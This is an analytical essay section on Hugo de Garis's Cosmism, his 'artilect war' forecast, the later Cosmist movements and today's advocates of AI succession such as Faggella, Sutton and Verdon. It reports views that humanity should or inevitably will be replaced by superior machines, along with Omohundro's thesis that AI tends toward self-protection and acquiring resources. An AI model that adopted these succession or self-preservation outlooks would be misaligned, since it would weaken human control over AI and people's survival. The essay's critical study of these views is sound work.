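His exchange with Kevin Warwick took place at a debate in Zurich on 22 March 2000. The heading he gave it on his website, which announced the first shot in the war, also labels him "Cosmist" and Warwick "Terran". The heading is mostly theatrical, since the two professors had only disagreed in public and neither had made threats. But it shows that by the spring of 2000 anyone with an internet connection could find out which side he was on.

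In his essay of February 2001, de Garis says he belongs to both camps. In the manuscript of the same year, he says he is a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private.

The formula doesn't accurately describe what he told people, because he revealed the private half too. He put the formula in a book meant for the widest possible readership, and he had already given it to a national magazine. In the manuscript's next chapter he openly states his "ultimate goal", which is for at least a portion of humanity to go Cosmist and succeed in building artilects.

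By "publicly", de Garis may have meant the purpose of his public campaign rather than what he hoped would happen, since he says in the next sentence that he is trying to raise the alarm. That reading is more sensible, but raising the alarm does not make him a Terran by his own definition, because a Terran wants a ban on artilects. De Garis wanted people to have the chance to impose a ban "if that is what most human beings choose", but he hoped they would not. It would be more accurate to call him, in 2001, a Cosmist who thought the majority should decide whether to build artilects.

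De Garis's willingness to talk to reporters is not much evidence either way about whether he was a complete Cosmist. He argues that he cannot be one, because if he were, he would keep quiet and get on with his work. But publicity could also help the Cosmists. He wanted Cosmism to become a religion, which would need people to promote it, and the interviews that alarmed future Terrans might also have attracted future Cosmists.

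His position hardly changed after 2001. At the second conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2009, he debated J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit. According to *Debate on AGI*, published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Hall argued that AI would lead to utopia, and de Garis that it would be catastrophic for humanity and cause the worst war ever fought. A Cosmist can agree with everything de Garis said there, although it sounds like a Terran's view, because he had never claimed that artilects would be good for people.

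In June 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that studies threats to human survival, posted the most recent interview with de Garis. *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* describes him as still torn between the grandeur of godlike machines and their danger. He is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions, but doubts that anyone can guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves.

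This persistence is some of the better evidence for his sincerity. By 2026 he had been retired for more than fifteen years and had no laboratory to finance. Someone who had invented the dilemma to attract grants would have had little reason to keep describing it in much the same way for 25 years, although people do keep up a public role out of habit, and the artilect war is what he is known for.

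### Awe, dread and reputation

De Garis says he carried on with work that frightened him because he felt religious awe at the thought of building something godlike. He calls himself "schizophrenic" about the work, using the word loosely to mean divided. He writes that he lies awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the war.

His dread is mostly about his descendants. He had two children from his first marriage, and he expected his grandchildren to live into the 2090s and probably die in the war. The Nazis gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he writes that he had to live for years with the consequences. He brings this up to explain why the prospect of being the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him, even though he would be proud on his deathbed to be known as the "father of the artificial brain".

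There is no good reason to think he made these feelings up, but they have much to do with his place in history. Both titles he imagines make him the father of something enormous. He feels partly responsible for the suffering to come because he regards evolutionary engineering as his invention and thinks artilect builders will depend on it. Yet he also says that if he fails to build an artificial brain, others will succeed. If that is true, his share of the responsibility is small, and he could have felt much less guilty than he did.

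De Garis said he spoke out so that humanity would be able to stop the Cosmists before they got too far. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that the rise of the artilect is probably inevitable. A warning is still worth giving if the outcome is not certain, and he may simply have wanted people to have a say even if they were likely to lose. But he asked only for a debate. He did not campaign for a particular law or limit, and he opposed stopping the research at that point.

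He also expected other people to bear the risk. He predicted that he would die peacefully in bed in the 2030s, and he was sorry to miss the artilects but relieved to miss the war. This does not make him insincere, since many people care intensely about what happens after their deaths, but it is easier to accept a gamble with human survival when one expects to die before the outcome.

### What CAM-Brain delivered

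De Garis's decision to continue would be strong evidence of his priorities if he had been close to building something dangerous, so it matters how far he got.

When de Garis announced his billion-neuron brain in 1993, most researchers were working with tens or hundreds of artificial neurons, and people laughed at him. He planned to grow his networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes its state at every clock tick based on the states of its neighbours. He wrote about 11,000 rules by hand to make networks grow on a flat grid. A three-dimensional version took him two more years and some 60,000 rules. In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, devised a much simpler model, and the engineer Michael Korkin began turning it into hardware.

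Korkin had a small budget and one full-time assistant. The manufacturer withdrew the chips he needed, and when he obtained the remaining stock, he had to test the chips himself. The first CAM-Brain Machine reached de Garis's laboratory in Japan in early 1999 with bugs that took until mid-2000 to remove. By 2001 there were four of these machines in the world. Each was priced at $400,000 to $500,000 and could update about 130 billion cells a second, which made it as fast as 10,000 personal computers at this task.

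The machine could hold about 75 million neurons, roughly a thousand in each module. De Garis points out that this is only one order of magnitude short of a billion. That is a fair claim about the hardware, which was an impressive achievement for such a small team, but he never filled the machine with a working brain. In early 2001 his group was still evolving modules one at a time. One could detect whether a line was moving up or down. Others did not evolve the way the group wanted, or did not evolve at all, and he admits that he had no theory of how to improve them.

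Shortly before he left Japan, de Garis promised readers of Times Higher Education a robot kitten with many behaviours that would be "very entertaining". He wrote that the challenge for 2000 was to design the architecture of its brain. A year later, he said this huge task still lay ahead and would take several years.

At one second per module, the machine could evolve a full set of 64,000 in under 18 hours. But people still had to choose each module's task, devise a way to score it and plan its connections. If this took just one hour per module, it would add up to about 32 years of full-time work. This suggests that once de Garis had removed the bottleneck in computing speed, he was limited by a shortage of people who knew what to ask the machine for. The profile *Hugo de Garis* on Ben Goertzel's website identifies a related weakness. The user had to specify exactly which outputs a network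 should give for which inputs, and many kinds of learning, such as learning to deal with other minds, don't work that way.

Wikipedia's editors were blunter in 2006. They said the method had produced simple functions such as XOR, a circuit that turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, but they found nothing that could be called a brain or even a serious robot controller. They reported that he received $1.4 million for the Japanese project and another $1 million at Starlab, which went bankrupt before he could deliver. He then announced a second-generation machine at Utah State University, but they saw no sign of progress there either.

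None of this came close to the danger he described. The CAM-Brain Machine selected circuits using tests that people had written, and it could not redesign itself, the ability that had worried him in 1989. Even at full capacity, it would have held fewer than one artificial neuron for every thousand neurons in a human brain. De Garis knew this. In the profile on Goertzel's website, he says that real AI is "still many decades away" and that "we still haven't a clue how the brain works".

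De Garis kept building machines, but this is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it seems. He thought that several decades of useful and fairly harmless machines would come first, so it would be premature to stop, and the painful decision about whether to build godlike machines would fall to later engineers. Even a strict Terran could have allowed the CAM-Brain Machine, because the ban that Terrans want starts at a much higher level of intelligence.

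De Garis's plans are better evidence of his sincerity than his results. He dreamed of national projects costing billions, and he hoped to build a new generation of machine every four or five years until he retired in his seventies. By then he expected to have a trillion trillion components to work with. This programme was the part of his work most likely to have led to artilects, if any of it could have, and he wanted to carry it out. He was still both building machines and predicting war in 2008, when he signed his paper on the coming war as director of the "China-Brain Project".

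But he retired in 2010, in his early sixties, and Danaylov reports that by 2012 he was studying advanced mathematics and physics and posting free lectures on them. That is an odd end to a career devoted to building godlike machines. He describes his longing for artilects powerfully, but it was not enough to keep him in the laboratory. He may have run out of money or patience, or he may simply have liked mathematics more.

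### Promoting the war

De Garis had learned to handle the press during his campaign for men's liberation in the 1980s. He divided women into "FIPs" (financially independent persons) and "fluffies", who lived on their husbands' earnings, and he called the men who supported fluffies "robots". He warned fluffies that they would need careers if they wanted to find a man. He writes that the media "lapped it up". Cosmism similarly has opposed camps, names that favour one of them, and a demand that everyone choose.

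De Garis seems to have believed what he said in his campaign about marriage, though his talent for publicity could suggest that he cared more about attention than about the cause. He was still defending his views on marriage in 2001, long after reporters had moved on. He also admitted that the campaign had trained him for publicity, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to pass off a stunt as a conviction.

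De Garis enjoyed the drama. In the spring of 2000, at about the time of the Zurich debate, he spent three weeks filming a ten-minute documentary segment with the Discovery Channel. The locations included a First World War cemetery at Ypres, where the German army had used poison gas, and a bleak stretch of mountains in Spain. He told visitors to his website that the film should reach several hundred million people. Bryan Moss saw it on television at two in the morning and described it in *Hugo de Garis*, a post to an internet discussion list. The film showed a nuclear bomb, human skulls and a ruined world, images the producers presumably chose. But de Garis himself says on screen that people often ask whether he is some sort of Frankenstein, and answers that he thinks he is.

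De Garis says in the manuscript that a Hollywood blockbuster would probably be the most effective way to spread his message, and that filmmakers in several countries had shown interest. By 2012 he was technical consultant to a film about species dominance, planned for release in 2013.

Some listeners thought this sort of publicity might do harm. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked on existential risk at Oxford, said in the same discussion that de Garis was exaggerating, and was perhaps making the conflict worse by setting it up in advance in "a very cartoonish manner" (quoted in Moss 2000, *Re: Hugo de Garis*). He gave de Garis credit for at least trying to think ahead. Moss replied that even this was too generous, because a story about a gigadeath war did nothing to address the philosophical questions.

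Sandberg's criticism matters more for judging de Garis's sincerity. In de Garis's 2008 scenario, the Cosmists arm themselves because they have read the Terrans' arguments for killing them, and he had been publishing those arguments for years. If he feared the war as much as he said, he might have tried to describe the disagreement in a way that made compromise easier. He could fairly answer that people need to hear about a danger early and ignore dull warnings, but he could have warned them without telling a colleague's side that the shooting had started. He seems to have wanted an exciting debate at least as much as a peaceful end to it.

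### What it cost him

Ridicule hurts a scientist, and de Garis got plenty of it. Many of his colleagues didn't take him seriously, and an American literary agent told him that an earlier draft of the book was quite well written but "fantastical", and so very hard to sell. He kept arguing for his view anyway, which suggests that he believed it.

He also gained from the attention. By 2001 he was a science fellow of the World Economic Forum at Davos, and his machine was in *Guinness World Records*. His forecast made his research sound momentous and gained credibility from it. In the manuscript he says he hopes his standing as a brain builder will help him raise the alarm.

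There is no sign that de Garis lost a job because of Cosmism. He left Japan after a quarrel with his manager, who had asked for credit on a paper he had not worked on, and about two thirds of the division's hundred or so researchers had to leave at the same time. Starlab closed because it ran out of money. The Brussels government gave him his million-dollar grant in 2000, when he was already talking to the press about billions of deaths, and universities in the United States and China hired him later. He continued both his work and his publicity, although a Terran might have resigned and the perfect Cosmist he describes would have given up the publicity.

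De Garis was willing to offend people when it did him no good. While a Japanese laboratory was paying for his machine, he was fairly open about his contempt for Japan, and in the manuscript he calls the country feudal and fascist. He did not usually adjust his opinions to suit his listeners, which makes it more likely that he also meant what he said about artilects. But his forecast of war depends on predicting how billions of strangers will behave, and a writer who dismisses whole nations in a few adjectives may not be a reliable guide to that. His claims about the value or the unpredictability of artilects do not depend on his judgment of people, so they have to be assessed separately.

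In his later political writing, including the 2010 book *Multis and Monos*, de Garis argues for "Globism", the creation of a democratic world state that he calls "Globa". He expects the internet to bring it about by spreading a common language and culture. He had noted in 1989 that a world state would be the body best able to enforce a ban on artilects, so a Cosmist who cared only about winning would have reason to oppose one. His support for it fits with his professed wish to let humanity decide, although he had other reasons for wanting a world government.

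### Goertzel's portrait

Goertzel knew de Garis slightly when he wrote the profile in about 2001. It opens with a fellow computer scientist asking Goertzel whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel answers that de Garis is certainly not crazy, though he is "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". He compares de Garis with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who had both warned about technology while continuing to work on it. Their work was only indirectly related to the dangers they described, whereas de Garis was trying to build the thing he said might destroy the world.

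Goertzel found the science more convincing than the politics. He doubted that there would be another world war, and thought that if one came it would be about religion, money or national pride. But he admired de Garis for facing large moral questions when most of their colleagues kept to narrow technical problems. Goertzel was a sympathetic witness who had his own version of cosmism, and de Garis later became an adviser to his company, Novamente.

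De Garis can want artilects built and be terrified of them without contradicting himself, so "contradictions" may be slightly the wrong word. Since about 1999 he has fairly consistently put the artilects first, though he finds that preference hard to live with. The contradictions are mainly in his slogans, such as the one about being Terran in public.

Most likely, de Garis sincerely felt both the awe and the dread, and was also a showman who presented them as dramatically as he could. His case is therefore decent evidence that an intelligent person can find Cosmism attractive while fully understanding that it might lead to human extinction, but much weaker evidence that such a person would act on it. His work on machines never put him in a position where he had to choose, and when he imagined having to choose with billions of deaths certain, he could not settle on an answer.

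## Who took up Cosmism

De Garis expected Cosmism to attract millions of people, including "first class minds" who would add arguments to his own. Hardly anyone has adopted it as he defined it, which means accepting that artilects may exterminate humanity. Several writers have used the name for a gentler outlook. Critics have attacked both versions, and at least one opponent of AI has used de Garis's vocabulary to warn against it.

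### The audience votes

De Garis's own evidence of support for Cosmism comes from asking audiences at the end of his talks to vote Cosmist or Terran. He expected about 10 per cent to vote Cosmist, but the first vote came out roughly even. He suspected that people who had only just met these ideas were voting almost at random, so he changed the talk to describe gigadeath more vividly and present the Terrans' arguments more forcefully. The votes still ranged from 40/60 to 60/40. He gradually came to think that individual people are divided on the question. Listeners told him afterwards that they felt as torn as he did, and only a minority seemed clearly in one camp.

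His first suspicion, that people were guessing, deserves more weight than he gave it. If 100 people each toss a coin, the result falls between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96 per cent of the time, which is the range he reports. He gives no counts or audience sizes, so nobody can check whether his votes differed from chance. Guessing would also help explain why he failed to move the vote, since people who were weighing the arguments should have shifted when he strengthened one side. Inner conflict could explain the result too, but people who are evenly torn and have to choose would vote much as if they were tossing a coin.

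Even an exact count would be weak evidence of public opinion. People who go to a lecture on artificial brains are probably keener on intelligent machines than most. They heard both cases from de Garis, who was a Cosmist at heart, in terms he had invented, and they could not answer "not yet". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults that offered that option. About 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, and 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development.

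If de Garis reported the votes accurately, they show only that many listeners were willing to raise a hand for Cosmism just after hearing that it might kill billions of people. Raising a hand did not commit them to anything. Some people in his audiences were so strongly opposed that they told him he deserved to be killed if he persisted. He answered that they were among the first Terrans.

### Extropians, conferences and magazines

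The Extropians, who seemed likely to support Cosmism, were transhumanists, mostly libertarian, who used an email list to discuss AI, life extension and copying minds into computers. Finney took no side when he told the list about de Garis in August 1997. He called the terminology confusing and joked that de Garis, who was still working on a brain of a million neurons, had "a ways to go before his machines take over". In the discussion of 2000, Moss and Sandberg were openly critical.

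One letter that de Garis prints in his manuscript comes closer to support. Its writer speaks for "Transhuman/Extropian/Cosmist individuals and societies", and may be one of the first people besides de Garis to adopt the label. But the writer thought the war belonged in bad science fiction and wanted people to respect artilects as they would any human. De Garis replied that this was naive because it relied on trust, and pointed to how people treat cows, pigs and ducks. A listener at the University of Melbourne suggested that artilects might gradually join human life until having a human body no longer seemed important. De Garis answered that he saw only distrust, hatred and eventually war. Both correspondents welcomed artilects without accepting the risk that defines his Cosmist.

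The 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence gave de Garis a professional audience, though this does not mean the organisers agreed with him. Goertzel co-edited the proceedings, which included both de Garis's paper on the artilect war and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals were. His paper became a standard reference for people who study the dangers of AI, while de Garis's remained a curiosity. One likely reason is that Omohundro described a mechanism that other researchers could analyse and dispute, whereas de Garis forecast political events several decades away.

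Transhumanist publications also featured de Garis. Ray Kurzweil's website published his February 2001 essay and his later essay on deism. In 2013 Goertzel titled a collection of interviews, including some with de Garis, *Between Ape and Artilect*. "Artilect" was a handy word for superhuman machines, and people could use it without wanting to build them at the risk of extinction.

### Goertzel's manifesto

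Goertzel, who had profiled de Garis years earlier, wrote the fullest account of Cosmism by anyone other than de Garis. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) calls de Garis a friend and colleague and includes him after the Russian cosmists in a short history of the word. He describes de Garis's version in a passage taken from Wikipedia that mentions neither the risk of extermination nor the war, then calls that version "generally harmonious" with his own, though not identical.

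Goertzel says he chose the name for lack of a better one. He thought "Transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity and "Singularitarianism" committed him to one kind of future. He traces the book's basic theme to the science fiction and Asian history he read before he was ten, and he had written about related ideas since he was about nineteen. De Garis is therefore part of the name's history, but he probably had little influence on the philosophy.

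Goertzel defines Cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. Its three main values are joy, growth and choice, for all sentient beings, not only oneself. The book lists ten convictions about the future, which Giulio Prisco drafted and Goertzel edited, followed by 27 of Goertzel's own principles. The IEET had published the principles on its website that January. In that version, *Some Cosmist Principles*, Goertzel (2010) warned that some of them might come across as "gobbledygook".

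Goertzel's more abstract principles concern mind and reality. He holds that everything has at least a trace of awareness, a view called panpsychism, and that the universe as a whole quite likely has some awareness too. He suggests thinking of the world as a collection of patterns, where a pattern represents something complex in a simpler form, and what counts as simpler depends on the observer. He treats the self as something the mind constructs, and thinks science, mathematics and language are powerful but limited tools. Other principles are closer to practical advice. For example, he thinks people can move beyond humanity without giving up family, sex, money or raspberry-flavoured chocolate, but should enjoy them reflectively.

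Goertzel shares de Garis's excitement about what may come after humanity. Both men expect minds far beyond the human level to spread through the universe, and both speak of building gods. Goertzel mentions the theory that the galaxy seems silent because civilisations destroy themselves once they develop advanced technology. De Garis similarly suspected that few species survive the transition from biology to artilects.

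But de Garis and Goertzel picture the universe very differently. De Garis's favourite argument relies on the universe being indifferent to whether people live or die, whereas Goertzel calls compassion one of its critical principles. Panpsychism, which holds that even stones have a little awareness, would also remove the worry that an artilect might feel nothing. It would not show that an artilect had a rich or happy life, and because it grants awareness to everything, it cannot explain why an artilect should matter more than a person.

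They also disagree about who would become godlike. Goertzel's first two convictions are that humans will merge with technology and that some will upload their minds, so in de Garis's terms many of Goertzel's Cosmists would be Cyborgists. Both men see that a person who changed too much might not survive the change. De Garis concluded that he might as well build an artilect from scratch. Goertzel prefers a "controlled ascent", slow enough for people to experience themselves becoming something greater. Goertzel's followers can therefore hope to enjoy whatever the new minds create, while de Garis tells his own followers that they would never understand it.

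Goertzel is also more cautious about religion than de Garis, who expects Cosmists to found a religion strong enough to fight a world war. Goertzel says that Cosmism is not a religion, though as a "post-religion" it might provide some of the same benefits, and he predicts that no Cosmist church will ever have much size or influence. He suggests that a service might be a cross between the Burning Man festival, with less debauchery, and a futurist conference, with fewer speeches.

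### Whether the change will be peaceful

Goertzel writes in the manifesto that Cosmism does not advocate human extinction. He argues that forcibly abolishing humans would violate the value of choice, so people who want to remain as they are should be free to do so. But he doesn't think humanity matters more than everything else. If he had to choose, he would prefer a joyful, free and growing world without humans to a static, depressing, fascist world of humans.

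That example makes the choice too easy, because the human world in it is miserable. De Garis asks whether people should risk a tolerable human world, with children and music, for something greater. Goertzel adds that if humanity's survival violently conflicted with higher values, the values would take priority, which brings him close to de Garis's ranking. But he thinks such a conflict is extremely unlikely, while de Garis expects it within a century.

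When someone asked Goertzel whether he would continue his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he replied that there was probably a better path to AI. He calls this "obsoleting the dilemma", which means using new technology or a new perspective to escape a choice between two bad options. When de Garis was asked a similar question about billions of deaths, he said he would have to live with the dilemma. Goertzel's approach is sensible when a third option exists, and people often give up looking too early. But it doesn't help if they find nothing, and he admits that a lasting guarantee of human well-being would be very hard to obtain.

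His last principle is the closest the manifesto comes to answering the artilect war. He writes that battles with the "enemies" of Cosmism are probably not the best way to achieve its goals. He accepts that people cannot avoid violent struggles entirely, but wants Cosmists to look for arrangements that benefit both sides. He also expects humans to be too weak, compared with the minds they create, to disturb the future much. That imbalance might prevent a war after those minds exist, but de Garis's war comes earlier, while the Terrans can still hope to stop anyone from building them.

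Goertzel's promise of free choice also works better for implants than for artilects. If one person uploads their mind and a neighbour does not, both can have what they want. But nobody can opt out of the danger from a machine that might kill everyone, so a Terran who wants to be left alone has to stop Cosmists from building it. Goertzel says that people who stay human must not be allowed to diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. A ban on superhuman AI would seem to do that, but he does not say how Cosmists should respond to one. De Garis takes this conflict seriously, though he may be wrong to expect billions of deaths.

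De Garis and Goertzel also use the arms race differently. De Garis cites it as a reason nobody will be able to stop the research. Goertzel thinks a well-organised, peaceful world would almost surely develop powerful technologies more carefully, but because some of the groups now working on them have military goals, he sees a strong case for developing beneficial versions quickly, before the destructive ones arrive. He also raises the possibility that humanity needs an "AI babysitter" to manage dangerous technology. A Terran would object that building a machine powerful enough for that job is itself dangerous.

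### Prisco and Abbott

Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist trained as a physicist, wrote the first draft of the ten convictions for the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a small group with a mailing list. According to the list, people will upload their minds, travel to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Prisco explained that "will" in the list expresses intention, not inevitability, whereas de Garis thinks humanity may be unable to stop the artilects. Resurrecting the dead is Fyodorov's idea, and de Garis's Cosmism contains nothing like it.

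Prisco (2010) praised Goertzel's manifesto as a blend of science and spirituality and a guide to living. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010) compared the ten convictions with his own beliefs as a Mormon transhumanist. He listed "Cosmist" among the names that transhumanists gave themselves, along with Buddhist, libertarian and Mormon, but the creed he discussed was Prisco and Goertzel's.

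Prisco did write about the artilect war, in a piece that Abbott describes and criticises in *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (2012). According to Abbott, Prisco was confident that Cosmists would not start the war, because he thought education and civilisation were making people gentler, as shown by their growing kindness to animals. He imagined the Cosmists moving to the stars and leaving behind an embassy for any Terrans who wanted to join them. He also described violence against scientists as the first shots of a Terran resistance, which he hoped would come to nothing.

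Abbott replied that Prisco was writing in the age of the largest meat industry in history. Most people in rich countries no longer kill animals, because slaughterhouse workers do it for them, often in terrible conditions. Abbott found Prisco's dreams fascinating, but worried that rich people who worshipped progress would overlook the harm that states and companies already do with technology. Anyone who attacked scientists would then look irrational, and Abbott feared that Cosmism might in this way encourage a crackdown on anarchists.

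The point about meat is strong and damages Prisco's case more than Abbott notices. De Garis uses farm animals to show how a superior species may treat an inferior one without hating it. If kindness to animals is the test of moral progress, that test gives little reason to trust either future humans or artilects. Prisco's optimism about the Cosmists also overlooks the Terrans, who strike first in de Garis's 2008 scenario. If people became gentler in general, that would restrain the Terrans too, but they would be acting out of fear for their families, and gentle people can be violent when they are frightened enough. De Garis had already rejected emigration to space because he expected the Terrans to follow.

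Prisco continued to develop the religious side. He presented *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (Prisco, 2015) at a Modern Cosmism meeting in New York in October 2015, arguing that advanced beings among the stars might be able to resurrect the dead and turn love and compassion into fundamental forces. He called this vision essentially equivalent to religion, though based on science.

Prisco's later writing is closer to de Garis's view of duty. In the interview *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) supports effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI at full speed. He would like the movement to be more humane, but only as far as possible, because "our cosmic destiny and duty comes before other things". He says humanity's role will have been to give life to a superior species, which he calls a beautiful destiny. He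 also thinks people will not be able to control superintelligent machines and that, if anything, the machines will control them.

De Garis could have written much of this, but Prisco names Goertzel, Fyodorov and Tsiolkovsky, not de Garis, as fellow cosmists. Prisco dismisses fear of AI as something politicians and the media encourage to control people, and he expects the machines to take humanity with them, partly by incorporating copies of human minds. He accepts the loss of control but does not think extermination is a serious danger, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence that people will knowingly take the risk de Garis describes.

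### The C in TESCREAL

Critics brought the word "Cosmism" to a wider public. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks they consider closely connected: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, modern Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They trace these outlooks to 20th-century eugenics and say that believers use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects, above all the attempt to build artificial general intelligence.

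By "modern Cosmism" they mean Goertzel's version, and they take its content from his manifesto. They mention de Garis mainly as a colleague of Goertzel's and an earlier user of the word. Their accusation would fit him poorly anyway, because they describe people who say AI must be built to save humanity, whereas he says it should be built even if humanity is lost.

Several writers have objected that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Rationalist forum LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist, although the acronym apparently implied that they were his close allies. That is one person's experience, but few people have spent more time among those who argue about superhuman AI, and Cosmists of either kind seem to be rare there. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that a small group may still matter. Goertzel did much to popularise the phrase "artificial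 general intelligence", which the leading AI companies now use, but a researcher can use that phrase without accepting his Cosmism, let alone de Garis's.

### A warning for opponents

Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, uses de Garis's vocabulary to frighten people away from AI. In *Countdown to Gigadeath*, written under the name joebot, he calls de Garis's future the most gruesome that any transhumanist has projected, and also the most honest. Many people in Silicon Valley promise abundance, whereas de Garis says openly that his machines may kill everyone. This admission is useful to an opponent of AI because it comes from a builder of artificial brains.

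Allen simplifies de Garis in ways that make him more alarming. He describes artilects as "basically AGI", meaning machines that can do many kinds of intellectual work, but de Garis meant something far more powerful. This makes a danger that de Garis placed late in the century seem to be arriving with the next product. Allen also describes him as choosing the Cosmists "gigadeath be damned", leaving out his nightmares and divided loyalties. But the passage Allen quotes about de Garis's ultimate goal is genuine, and it supports the main charge.

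Allen also suggests that de Garis's real importance may be his influence on Chinese technology. De Garis ended his career in China. Allen quotes Huang Tiejun, the dean of an AI academy in Beijing, who said that humans evolve too slowly and asked why they should wait for superintelligence. That sounds like Cosmism, but Huang doesn't mention de Garis in the quote, and an engineer could easily reach the same view independently. Allen says that nobody knows how much technology de Garis and Goertzel passed on.

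Allen took a vivid story about the enemy from de Garis, but he doesn't call himself a Terran. He places himself between the doubters and the true believers and thinks an ordinary nuclear war may well come first.

### The size of the following

De Garis predicted in 2001 that millions of people would feel torn between the two camps within a few years, and that the feeling might be "all over the planet" within a decade. Millions of people now worry about AI, but very few call themselves Cosmists or Terrans.

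No organisation, membership, fund or laboratory policy is known to have come from de Garis's Cosmism. A small club could have gone unnoticed, but his friends would probably have mentioned a sizeable movement in their writing. In 2010, Goertzel wrote that a confederation of Cosmists could emerge one day. The closest existing examples he gave were the Order of Cosmic Engineers and the Turing Church, another group associated with Prisco, and he described both as tiny. In 2012, Abbott was surprised by how many prominent people at the IEET embraced Cosmism as a religion, but was referring to Prisco's version.

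The only organisation de Garis mentions is Artilect Productions Inc., a small Hollywood film company he helped found, which hoped to make a film called *Artilect*. Laboratories and governments funded him to build artificial brains, not to promote Cosmism.

The people most attracted to superhuman machines mostly hope to benefit from them, by living longer, becoming more intelligent or joining the machines. Goertzel and Prisco's gentler version of Cosmism offers them that hope, while de Garis's does not. That is probably why the gentler version found more followers, though even those seem to have been few.

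## Whether today's advocates of AI succession hold the same view

Very few people call themselves Cosmists, but several well-known people in AI now say that machines may or should take humanity's place. Most differ from de Garis on at least one important point. Some want the successor to be conscious, some think the change will come whatever people do, and some expect humans to become part of the successor. None of the best-known advocates predicts anything like the artilect war.

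### What the successor must be like

Daniel Faggella, an American AI market researcher, holds meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. Sigal Samuel attended his September 2025 symposium in New York and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Some guests worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

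In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) sums up Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Of the current positions, this is the closest to Cosmism.

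Unlike de Garis, Faggella sets conditions. He writes that a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and new forms of value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, though he is open to a future in which digital species replace humanity. De Garis's artilect needs only godlike intelligence, so a machine that felt nothing would qualify, but Faggella could refuse to build it. He also wants governments to coordinate so that a race between them doesn't produce an unworthy successor. For now, a Terran could support some of the same restrictions.

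Faggella's conditions protect people only if someone can check whether they have been met. Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness, and a machine trained on human writing may describe feelings whether or not it has any. It is also unclear who has to "gladly" prefer the successor. If humanity as a whole has to, that condition may not be met for a very long time.

Faggella has a further reason for caution. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest thing there is, whereas de Garis thinks countless civilisations have already built artilects. If Faggella is right, a failed attempt that killed everyone might end the only consciousness in the universe.

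Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. "On the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." He accepts extinction at least as readily as de Garis does, and much more cheerfully. A biologist at the same table wanted to merge with AI, which makes him a Cyborgist in de Garis's terms, and expected only a select group to make the transition.

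### Duty and inevitability

The computer scientist Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, his field's highest honour, for work on machines that learn from rewards. In 2023 he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the inevitable succession from humanity to AI. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel his reasons in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and can decide how the world should be run.
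2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. His first premise, that no single authority governs the world, is true, but countries have sometimes restrained a technology without a world government, as when they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. His fourth premise, that the most intelligent beings gain power over time, is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries, although a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more.

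If succession is inevitable, nobody can have a duty to bring it about. Sutton is more consistent about this than de Garis, who says both that humanity ought to build artilects and that it may be unable to stop itself. Sutton leaves people mostly a choice of attitude. They can regard the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He hopes to raise the machines with good values, as parents do with children, but he does not make this a condition of letting them take over.

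Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, comes closer to asserting a duty. Vox quotes him as calling e/acc a "meta-religion" based on "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. In this view, people can best help by developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon has also written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

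Verdon's argument starts from thermodynamics. Under some conditions, matter supplied with energy from outside tends to arrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of it. Living things are good at this and intelligent ones are better, so Verdon infers that the universe favours intelligence. But we don't have a duty to create something just because it dissipates energy effectively, as a forest fire also does. De Garis had the same problem when he tried to derive a duty from evolution. In 2022 Verdon also dismissed the worry that the future might belong to unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because he expected conscious ones to outcompete them. So he only predicts the consciousness that Faggella requires, and nobody knows whether the prediction is true.

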